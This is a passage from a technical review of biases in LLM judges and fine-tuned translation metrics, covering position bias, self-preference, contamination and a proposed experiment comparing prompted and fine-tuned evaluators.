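| Whichever answer came first | 24 |
| Whichever answer came second | 6 |

The flip rate is 30%. To measure the direction of the effect, count how often the judge chose the answer in first place. In the 70 stable pairs it did so once per pair, and in the 24 first-place pairs it did so twice. That makes 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%, and

$$\text{position bias}=\left|P(\text{first})-0.5\right|=0.09$$

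If 15 of the 30 flips had gone each way, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the position bias would be zero and the order of the answers would only add noise.

Whether the bias can act as a shortcut depends on the order of answers in the test data. Suppose people agree with the judge on 60 of the 70 stable pairs. If the better answer comes first in a random half of all pairs, the judge will be right on about half of the 30 unstable pairs, for an overall accuracy of about 75%. Accuracy rises to 84% if the better answer always comes first and falls to 66% if it always comes second.

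Position would then be a spurious correlate, and relying on it would count as a shortcut. This can happen in practice, because RewardBench stores the preferred answer first in every pair, so Norman and colleagues randomised the order when they used the benchmark.

#### Current rates

Earlier studies had found flip rates of 25% to 50%. In tests by Norman and colleagues in March and April 2026, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder and have objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Order probably has more influence when the better answer is hard to identify. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

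Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, nearly twice that of GPT-4o. Repeating a test with the answers in the same order does not reveal this bias. Qwen3 8B's reliability across repeated runs was 0.992 out of 1, even though it had the largest bias.

Small models can be far less stable than these medians suggest. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs when the answer order was swapped, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%.

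The direction of a model's position bias can change from one study to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared machine-written summaries, and when its verdict depended on their order, it favoured the second summary 273 times and the first 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary 794 times and the first once, although its position bias in the tests by Norman and colleagues was only 0.041. A developer therefore can't use the bias measured in one study to correct a judge's verdicts in another.

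#### Scoring one text at a time

Answer order can't affect an evaluator that receives only one candidate at a time. COMET, MetricX and the GEMBA judges all score translations separately, so position bias explains none of the WMT differences between them. Position bias becomes a confound when researchers compare a judge that receives two answers together with a reward model that scores each answer alone.

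Scoring answers one at a time still leaves some effects of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges score a single answer with a rubric, a written list of what to assess, changing the order within the rubric changes the scores. Balancing the order instead of keeping it fixed changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the smallest bias.

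#### Swapping answers, in use and in training

The simplest remedy for order bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls and ignores how sure the judge was. Wang and colleagues instead add the judge's probabilities for each answer across the two orders. If answer A gets 55% and B 35% in one order, and A gets 30% and B 60% in the other, the sums are 85 for A and 95 for B, so B wins.

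Fine-tuning can also reduce a judge's dependence on answer order. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 tasks with answers from 11 open models, paired the answers at random, and had GPT-4 score each pair and explain its scores. They then trained Vicuna chat models of three sizes on 100,000 of these judgments. To save time, JudgeLM gives its two scores first and explains them only if the user asks.

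To reduce position bias, they copied training examples with the answers in reverse order and swapped GPT-4's scores to match, a method they call swap augmentation. A model that relied on position would then make mistakes during training. The table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter model with 3,500 training examples, and includes a version that wrote its explanation before its scores.

| Version | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured first answer | Favoured second answer | Agreement with GPT-4 |
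|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% | 75.9% |
| With swapped copies | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% | 76.5% |
| Explanation first | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% | 75.5% |

The swapped copies made the verdicts more consistent. Explaining first mostly evened out the direction of the flips. This reduces position bias as Norman and colleagues measure it, but leaves almost as many unreliable verdicts.

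Larger models and more data helped more. With all of the training techniques, the 33-billion-parameter model reached the same verdict in both orders for 91.4% of pairs, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4, the prompted judge whose verdicts it was trained on. Fine-tuning had made it less dependent on order than GPT-4. The experiment shows that balanced training data can reduce this dependence, as the coverage view predicts, but it does not test fine-tuning on human scores.

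JudgeLM also shows that fine-tuned judges can depend on the prompt's format. When the prompt included a reference answer, a version trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 in 73.1% of cases, compared with 80.2% for a version trained with them. The mismatch also led the version trained without them to favour the first answer in 29.4% of pairs. Training on a mix of both formats removed the gap.

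### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of its model family, higher than their quality justifies. A high win rate for the judge's own answers is not enough to show self-preference, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent quality judgment from the score a judge gives its own answer.

With pairs of answers, human verdicts can separate deserved from undeserved favour. In this invented example, a judge compares its own answers with another model's:

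| People preferred | Pairs | Judge chose its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's answer | 60 | 54 |
| The other model's answer | 40 | 14 |

The judge chose its own answer in 68 of the 100 pairs. Of those choices, 54 were deserved and 14 were not, and in another 6 pairs the judge rejected its own answer although people preferred it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the difference between the judge's verdicts and the true ones as

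$$\text{bias}=(1-a)\,u-a\,(1-d)$$

where *a* is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, *u* is how often the judge chooses its own worse answers, and *d* is how often it chooses its own better ones. Here the bias is 0.40 × 0.35 − 0.60 × 0.10, or 0.08. The part that matters for self-preference is *u*, 35% in this case.

Even that 35% may be unrelated to who wrote the answers. A judge that gave a wrong answer to a difficult question will often fail to recognise the right one, whoever wrote it. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's losing answers with other models' losing answers to the same questions. If the judge in the example chooses these replacements in 30% of cases, only the remaining 5 percentage points can be self-preference.

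#### What earlier studies measured

Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, found signs of self-preference in GEMBA-MQM, which ran on GPT-4. It often judged GPT-4's translations to be free of errors when annotators had marked some. The annotations don't establish why this happened. GPT-4 may overlook in a translation the same mistakes it makes when translating. GEMBA-MQM overrated GPT-4's translations even though it was the best of the tested metrics at identifying flawless translations in general.

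Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own texts because they recognise them. According to Roytburg and colleagues, the study found that self-recognition and self-preference were correlated in news summarization. This correlation could also arise if a familiar style affects both.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, including this one, with their control added. The table gives the average probability that a judge chose its own losing output, and how much this exceeded the probability that it chose another model's losing output.

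| Task | Judge | Chose own losing output | Excess over others' losing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4% | 3.1 points |
| German–English translation | Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 3.1 points |
| German–English translation | Gemma 2 9B | 23.3% | 8.1 points |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

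Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own losing summaries than those of other models. But some larger models kept a substantial bias, as the last row shows. Having the judge reason step by step first did not reliably help.

Most of what earlier studies called self-preference was error rather than bias under Zhou and colleagues' definition. The result for translation is less certain because a panel of three language models, rather than people, decided which translation was better.

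Other recent measurements in translation are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *M-GATE* (2026) compared each of three judges with the average of the other two and found a small excess in the scores judges gave their own model's output (0.035, 95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.056). Most of the excess came from Google's judge. In *MITRA-Swarm*, the judge that guided the system scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did. *MITRA-Swarm* attributes this to self-preference, but that judge may be more lenient in general, and it had also helped shape the output. Neither comparison used human scores to check which judge was right.

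Self-preference may be stronger in languages that models handle less well. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) studied models that write test passages, translate them and judge the results. Each model has characteristic phrasing, and the researchers argue that this makes its own passages easier for it to translate and leads it to score its own translations higher. In low-resource languages a model uses a narrower range of phrases, so its outputs are more distinctive.

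#### When favouring itself helps a judge

Self-preference can be a shortcut if the judge's own model is among the best systems. Annotators ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first in the 2025 WMT translation task. If a Gemini judge had given extra points to Gemini's translations, that alone would have brought its scores closer to the annotators'. The advantage would disappear on a test set where Gemini's translations were no better than the others. Self-preference lowers agreement with annotators if the judge's own model is weak.

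Self-preference confounds comparisons with fine-tuned metrics when the judge scores models from its own family. The simplest remedy is to leave that family out of the results or use a judge from a different developer. Averaging judges from several developers, as in *M-GATE*, reduces the effect. The judge's prompt should also omit who wrote each text, because authorship labels alone can shift scores, as in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*.

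### Do fine-tuned metrics favour machine output?

COMET does not generate translations, so it cannot favour its own, but a metric can still give higher scores to text that resembles what its underlying model would generate. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that any reference-free metric is in effect a generation model, because it scores every possible output for a given source and some output must score highest. Comparing systems by such a metric therefore rewards them for approaching that output.

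The clearest case is Prism-src, a metric not tuned on human scores. It rates a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. One German test sentence says that a man is not ill but has a mighty hangover, using the word *Kater*, which can also mean "tomcat". A translation saying that he had a powerful cat scored −0.4, higher than the correct human translation, which scored −1.6. On German–English data from WMT 2019, only one translation system scored lower on Prism-src than the human reference translations.

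COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET, showed this bias less. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained on human assessments, including assessments of human translations. If they are right, fine-tuning on human scores reduced a preference that came from the underlying model, contrary to what the score-pool view would suggest. But the two metrics also differ in design, so training may not be the only cause.

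Fine-tuned metrics built on general language models could show something closer to self-preference. For example, MetricX-25 is built on Gemma 3 and might favour translations by Gemma models. The self-preference studies described here tested prompted judges, not fine-tuned metrics, so they don't show whether this happens.

More recent evidence on both kinds of evaluator comes from literary translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers compare published translations of 15 novels with machine translations of the same passages. The novels were in French, Polish and Japanese, and their English translations came out in 2025 or 2026, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. A group of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced the machine translations.

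When readers compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they preferred the human translation to the machine translation in 522 of 772 cases. After reading whole excerpts of about 8,000 words, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, too few to rule out chance. They could not reliably tell which translation was human. MetricX-QE, CometKiwi and a prompted judge all favoured the machine translations.

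The judge's result is weaker evidence than the metrics' because the agents had revised their drafts using a modified version of the judge's questions. The readers also did not compare the translations with the originals, so some of their preferences may reflect style that an accuracy metric is not meant to reward. Even so, a metric trained on human scores and a judge without such training can evidently both favor machine output. FACET's low ranking of translations that people wrote from scratch may be another example.

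One possible cause, which Kim and colleagues suggested for FACET, is a preference for translations that stay close to the source. Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, cite work in which quality-estimation metrics and smaller prompted judges scored literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones. Their own study covers famous lines from Soviet comedies, which often lose their humour when translated literally. Neither the reference-free metrics nor a prompted judge that read the whole text agreed with people about these lines.

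A second prompted evaluation did track the human verdicts. Its prompt had the judge assess each line separately against a reference translation that a person had approved. This directed the judge to the passages that mattered and required no training on human scores.

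## What a like-for-like comparison needs

When a prompted judge outperforms a fine-tuned metric, fine-tuning is only one possible reason. COMET-22 and GPT-4.1, both in the 2025 WMT evaluation, differ in at least five ways.

| | COMET-22 | GPT-4.1 as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | XLM-RoBERTa large, from 2019 | GPT-4.1, from 2025 |
| Human translation scores in training | WMT 2017–2019 and one other collection | not disclosed |
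| Reference translation | yes | no |
| Instructions | none | a template modelled on error span annotation |
| Output | continuous score | score from 0 to 100, with many ties |

Comparing these two evaluators helps a developer decide which to use, but it can't show how training on human scores affects a model. That would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they had that training.

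### How much the other differences matter

Two entries at WMT25 show how much a reference can raise a metric's score. TASER, which prompts OpenAI's o3, scored 0.499 at the segment level without a reference and 0.549 with one, according to Lavie and colleagues. That gain of 0.050 equals COMET-22's segment-level lead over GPT-4.1, which was run without a reference. At the system level, the reference added only 0.013 for TASER but 0.046 for MetricX-25.

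Worked examples and written reasoning can also change a judge's results. *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task* (Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator that prompts Gemma 3 27B to reason before it scores. An optimisation program chose the prompt's worked examples and adjusted its instructions. The evaluator's segment-level accuracy on English–Czech translations from 2023 was 0.386, compared with 0.330 without the optimised prompt and the reasoning. However, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) found that worked examples did not improve four other models' agreement with annotators.

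Successive versions of one metric are hard to compare too. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) replaced MetricX-24's backbone, mT5, with Gemma 3. Segment-level accuracy without a reference rose from 53.0% to 57.2% on Japanese–Chinese. They think Gemma 3 understands these languages better, but they had also changed the input format and the training procedure. They had the resources for only one training run per experiment, so the size of chance differences between runs is unknown.

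Fine-tuned metrics also differ widely in their training data. Juraska and colleagues trained one version of their Gemma metric only on direct assessments and another only on MQM scores. The first was better at ranking English–Spanish systems, by 82.1% to 78.6%, and the second was better on single English–German segments, by 54.7% to 50.4%. MetricX's training data also include artificial examples of faults that are rare in WMT data, such as fluent translations unrelated to the source, so its results don't isolate the effect of training on human scores.

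The label "fine-tuned" can be misleading. Lavie and colleagues apply it to the Gemma 3 27B evaluator from Charles University, but that evaluator is a prompted judge. Its developers used 2,160 human scores to choose the prompt and did not change the model's weights.

Comparisons of judges in chat evaluation have the same problems. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned judges on answers with 11 kinds of injected bias, but the three fine-tuned judges each had a different backbone. Zhou and colleagues found general-purpose judges more robust than fine-tuned judges that write out their verdicts, and suggest that current fine-tuning may encourage reliance on superficial features. After they added an irrelevant feature, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 10.2% of its correct verdicts and the fine-tuned Auto-J reversed 38.5%, but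 Auto-J is an older model with 13 billion parameters. Among judges of similar size, the prompted Qwen2.5 7B reversed 26.9% and the fine-tuned Selene 8B reversed 23.9%.

### Contamination

A model's training data may include published test data, as Kocmi and Federmann warned about GPT-4, and this can include the human scores. The model might then memorize the scores of particular translations, which would inflate its agreement with annotators. It might also learn general patterns from old scores, such as which kinds of source tend to get low ones. In that case it could have the shortcuts that, according to the score-pool view, it lacks.

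Researchers can only assume that a closed model was never trained on human scores of translations, because many of those scores are public. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25 entirely on public WMT data, whose direct assessments alone cover nearly 50 language pairs. Any developer who collects text from the web could have picked up the same files. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) warn in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* that their test data, from 2022 and 2023, may have been in the training data of the models they prompted.

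OpenAI released GPT-4.1 before annotators scored the WMT25 translations, so the model cannot have memorised those scores. It could still have learned from the scores of earlier years, and a new test set does not rule that out. This possibility matters more to the score-pool view than memorisation of the test scores.

Almaghout and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about whether judges have memorised published scores. In 2026 they ran judges on WMT23 translations, whose scores had long been public, and on an internal collection of web texts in 70 language pairs. Judges that had memorised the WMT23 scores should have agreed unusually well with those annotators. But for both language pairs tested, the annotators agreed with one another better than with the judges, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the annotators on Chinese–English. Results on the internal texts were similar. This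 makes large-scale memorisation unlikely for these models. However, the researchers did not design the comparison to detect contamination, and the two collections differ in their texts and annotators.

A more direct test is to give a model the beginning of a published score file and measure how accurately it continues the file. Repeating the test with an unpublished file in the same format would show how often the model guesses correctly by chance. Researchers can also search the training data itself if the developer has published it along with the model's weights.

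### One backbone, with and without fine-tuning

Several recent studies come closer to a fair comparison. Most of them measure only agreement with annotators.

At Phrase, fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about 100,000 segments of internal data raised its F1 score for finding translation errors from 0.184 to 0.267. The newer GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.228 without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning helped more than switching to the newer model did. But part of the gain from fine-tuning could have come from a shortcut that also worked on the test data.

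*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more mixed result for Latxa 70B, a model developed for Basque. Fine-tuning slightly improved its agreement with the reference judgments on conciseness, readability and insightfulness, but lowered it on most other criteria, including factuality. The authors conclude that prompting is preferable when the only training data come from another domain. This pattern could arise because the model learned to rely on style or because it lost some factual knowledge during training.

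Hrabal and colleagues also show how much the training labels matter when the backbone stays the same. Phrase first trained XLM-RoBERTa on machine translations that people had corrected, using the similarity between the original and corrected translations as the quality score. It then trained copies of that model further, either on MQM scores or on a mixture of both kinds of label. The table gives Kendall's tau on two test sets.

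| Training labels | MQM test set | WMT22 quality-estimation set |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | 0.095 | 0.276 |
| Corrections, then MQM scores | 0.262 | 0.006 |
| Corrections, then a mixture | 0.257 | 0.308 |

Training on MQM scores alone improved results on test data from the same source but removed nearly all agreement on the other set. Training on the mixture kept almost all of the improvement and avoided that loss, as expected under the coverage view. The near-zero tau may partly reflect a technical fault, since training on MQM scores alone with a different backbone, RemBERT, lowered tau on the WMT22 set only from 0.300 to 0.257.

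#### Human scores or a judge's scores

Wang, Arnoult and Kamran trained two versions of COMET with the same architecture, one on human MQM annotations and one on annotations by GPT-4o. On Chinese–English, the two versions had similar agreement with annotators (tau of 0.290 for the version trained on human labels and 0.272 for the version trained on GPT-4o's). On English–German, the version trained on human labels was clearly better, at 0.243 against 0.137.

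If human scores are a special source of shortcuts, the first version should also rely more on features such as length. The experiment measured only agreement, but it could have tested this with pairs of equally good translations. It also trained each version only once.

#### Gemma 3 at WMT25

The table compares three of the WMT25 entries that used Gemma 3 without a reference. The "selected systems" column leaves out translation systems that developers might have tuned to automatic metrics.

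| Evaluator | Backbone | Use of human scores | System level, all systems | System level, selected systems | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25-QE | Gemma 3 12B | to train the weights | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.524 |
| UvA-MT | Gemma 3 12B | none | 0.466 | 0.374 | 0.464 |
| Charles University (mr7.2.1) | Gemma 3 27B | to choose the prompt | 0.760 | 0.761 | 0.467 |

MetricX and UvA-MT share a backbone, but UvA-MT measures how probable the translation is under the model, without asking it for a judgment. Its poor result therefore doesn't show how well Gemma 3 12B would do as a prompted judge.

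The Charles University evaluator is a prompted judge, but its backbone has more than twice as many parameters as MetricX's. It ranked systems better than MetricX, by 0.079 across all systems and by only 0.014 across the selected ones. Most of its lead came from the excluded translation systems, which developers may have tuned to metrics. MetricX may share shortcuts with those metrics, which would fit the score-pool view. But the two evaluators also differ in model size and output format, so other explanations are possible.

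None of these translation comparisons measured shortcuts directly. Domhan and Zhu came closest by comparing prompted and fine-tuned GPT-4o on texts of different lengths, but they counted missed errors and did not test for a preference between equally good translations.

#### A direct measurement for chat answers

Zhou and colleagues did measure bias in prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same model, Qwen2.5 7B. Their sensitivity rate compares the verdicts before and after they add an irrelevant feature:

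$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before}}$$

Some copies of the model were fine-tuned to write out a verdict and others to output a score for each answer. The training data for some copies was ordinary preference data, while for others it also included wrong answers with attractive but irrelevant features. Only nine of the twelve bias tests work with the scoring versions, so the table includes the prompted model's result on the same nine, calculated from its results for each bias.

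| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Output | Bias tests | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | verdict | 12 | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | verdict | 12 | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Fine-tuning with bias examples | verdict | 12 | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Prompted | verdict | 9 | 68.2% | – | 24.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | score | 9 | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
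| Fine-tuning with bias examples | score | 9 | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model less sensitive when it wrote verdicts and more sensitive when it gave scores. Sensitivity in the scoring version rose by 8.7 percentage points, from 24.6% to 33.3%, with a 95% margin of about 2.7 points for the choice of test pairs. The scoring version was also more accurate on unaltered pairs, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. The score-pool view predicts this combination, but the output format changed along with the training. Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity in the versions that wrote verdicts, where the format stayed the same.

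The training data had a larger effect than the training objective. Adding the bias examples without changing the objective cut the scoring version's sensitivity by 19 points, from 33.3% to 14.4%, while changing only the objective cut it by 3 points. The last version in the table combines both changes. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B also differed in sensitivity, at 11.4% and 23.3%, although their accuracy on unaltered pairs was nearly the same, at 83.0% and 83.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity to larger and better-curated preference data.

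The sensitivity rate has two weaknesses. First, it counts random changes in verdict as well as systematic ones. When the features were added, the prompted model reversed 886 correct verdicts, but it also corrected 416 wrong ones. Second, most of the tests add the feature to the worse answer, so a judge that has learned to penalize the feature will pick the better answer because of the feature rather than the answer's quality. This may be why the versions trained with bias examples became more accurate after the features were added.

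Bharadwaj and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection in reward models. Their additional training reduced the models' disagreement with people about vague answers and jargon, but raised it from 12.6% to 17.3% for answers formatted as lists. This happened because the original models' preference for lists had roughly matched people's, and retraining made it too weak.

The study by Zhou and colleagues is still the closest match to the question, but it concerns chat answers, and its models learned from preferences between answers rather than from quality scores.

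### A proposed experiment

An experiment on translation could avoid these problems in six steps.

1. **Choose the model.** Use an open model whose developer has published all its training data, including the data for preference tuning. Search the data for WMT scores, and choose another model if they are there.

2. **Create three arms.** Prompt one copy of the model. Fine-tune a second on ordinary WMT scores and a third on the same number of scores from data that are balanced for certain features. Give all three the source and the candidate without a reference, and use the same kinds of instruction. In every arm, read the score as the probability-weighted average of the possible answers, so that output format and ties do not differ between arms.

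3. **Repeat each arm.** Write five prompts before seeing any results and keep them all. Train five copies for each fine-tuned arm, each on a different random sample of the scores.

4. **Choose the features.** Candidates include length, the number of names and closeness to the source's word order. Measure how each one correlates with human scores in the ordinary training data, which shows what shortcut a model could learn there. Balance the third arm's data for some of these features and leave the others alone, to see whether the benefit spreads.

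5. **Build the test pairs.** For each feature, prepare 2,000 pairs of translations that differ in that feature. Rewrite both versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, since rewriting only one could introduce other differences. Keep a pair only if professional annotators independently rate the two versions as equally good. Add control pairs in which one version contains a real error.

6. **Calculate the sensitivity.** For each feature *f*, let $p_f$ be the percentage of pairs in which the evaluator scores the version with more of the feature higher, counting ties as half. The sensitivity is

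$$d_f=p_f-50$$

A value of zero means the judge has no preference, a positive value means it favors the feature, and a negative value means it penalizes the feature. Because neither version is better, a judge gets no credit for penalizing the feature.

The control pairs are necessary because an evaluator that scored translations at random would also have a sensitivity of zero. An evaluator must detect real errors before it can count as free of shortcuts.

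#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the feature is brevity, and shorter translations scored higher in the ordinary training data. The table shows how often each copy preferred the shorter version. The standard error is the standard deviation of the five results divided by √5.

| Arm | Five results (%) | Mean | Standard error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 44, 47, 46, 49, 44 | 46 | 0.95 | −4 |
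| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57, 60, 58, 61, 59 | 59 | 0.71 | +9 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 51, 53, 50, 52, 49 | 51 | 0.71 | +1 |

To compare the strength of two preferences that point in opposite directions, ignore the signs. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a preference 9 − 4 = 5 points stronger than the prompted arm's. The standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{0.95^2+0.71^2}\approx1.18$$

With only five results per arm, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either side of the estimated difference, from 2.2 to 7.8 points. It excludes zero, so the prompted model relies less on length than its ordinarily fine-tuned copies. The interval accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts and training samples. A full analysis would also resample the test pairs, which would widen the interval.

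A study that used only the first prompt and the first training sample would have found preferences of 6 and 7 points and concluded that fine-tuning made almost no difference.

Balanced fine-tuning reduces the preference by 8 points (interval 5.7 to 10.3) compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Its mean of 51% is compatible with no preference, which would be 50%. The prompted arm's interval, about 43% to 49%, excludes 50%.

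In this example each view would be partly right. Fitting ordinary human scores created a strong shortcut, the prompted model had a weaker one in the opposite direction, and better data removed the problem. Other results would favour one view more clearly:

| Result across the features | View it favours |
|---|---|
| The prompted arm stays near 50%, and both fine-tuned arms move away from it, even with balanced data | score-pool |
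| The prompted arm is as far from 50% as the ordinary fine-tuned arm, or further | own-shortcuts |
| The ordinary fine-tuned arm moves away from 50%, the balanced arm stays near it, and any preferences in the prompted arm match patterns in its published training data | coverage |

Testing features that the researchers did not balance would show how practical the coverage view's remedy is. If balancing length also weakens the preference for translations with few names, developers may not need to anticipate every shortcut. If balancing length only makes the model rely on names instead, developers would have to find and balance each feature separately.

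The experiment would need at least one more backbone before anyone could generalise from it, because the same training can affect backbones differently. At Phrase, one training step nearly eliminated XLM-RoBERTa's agreement with one test set but left most of RemBERT's intact.
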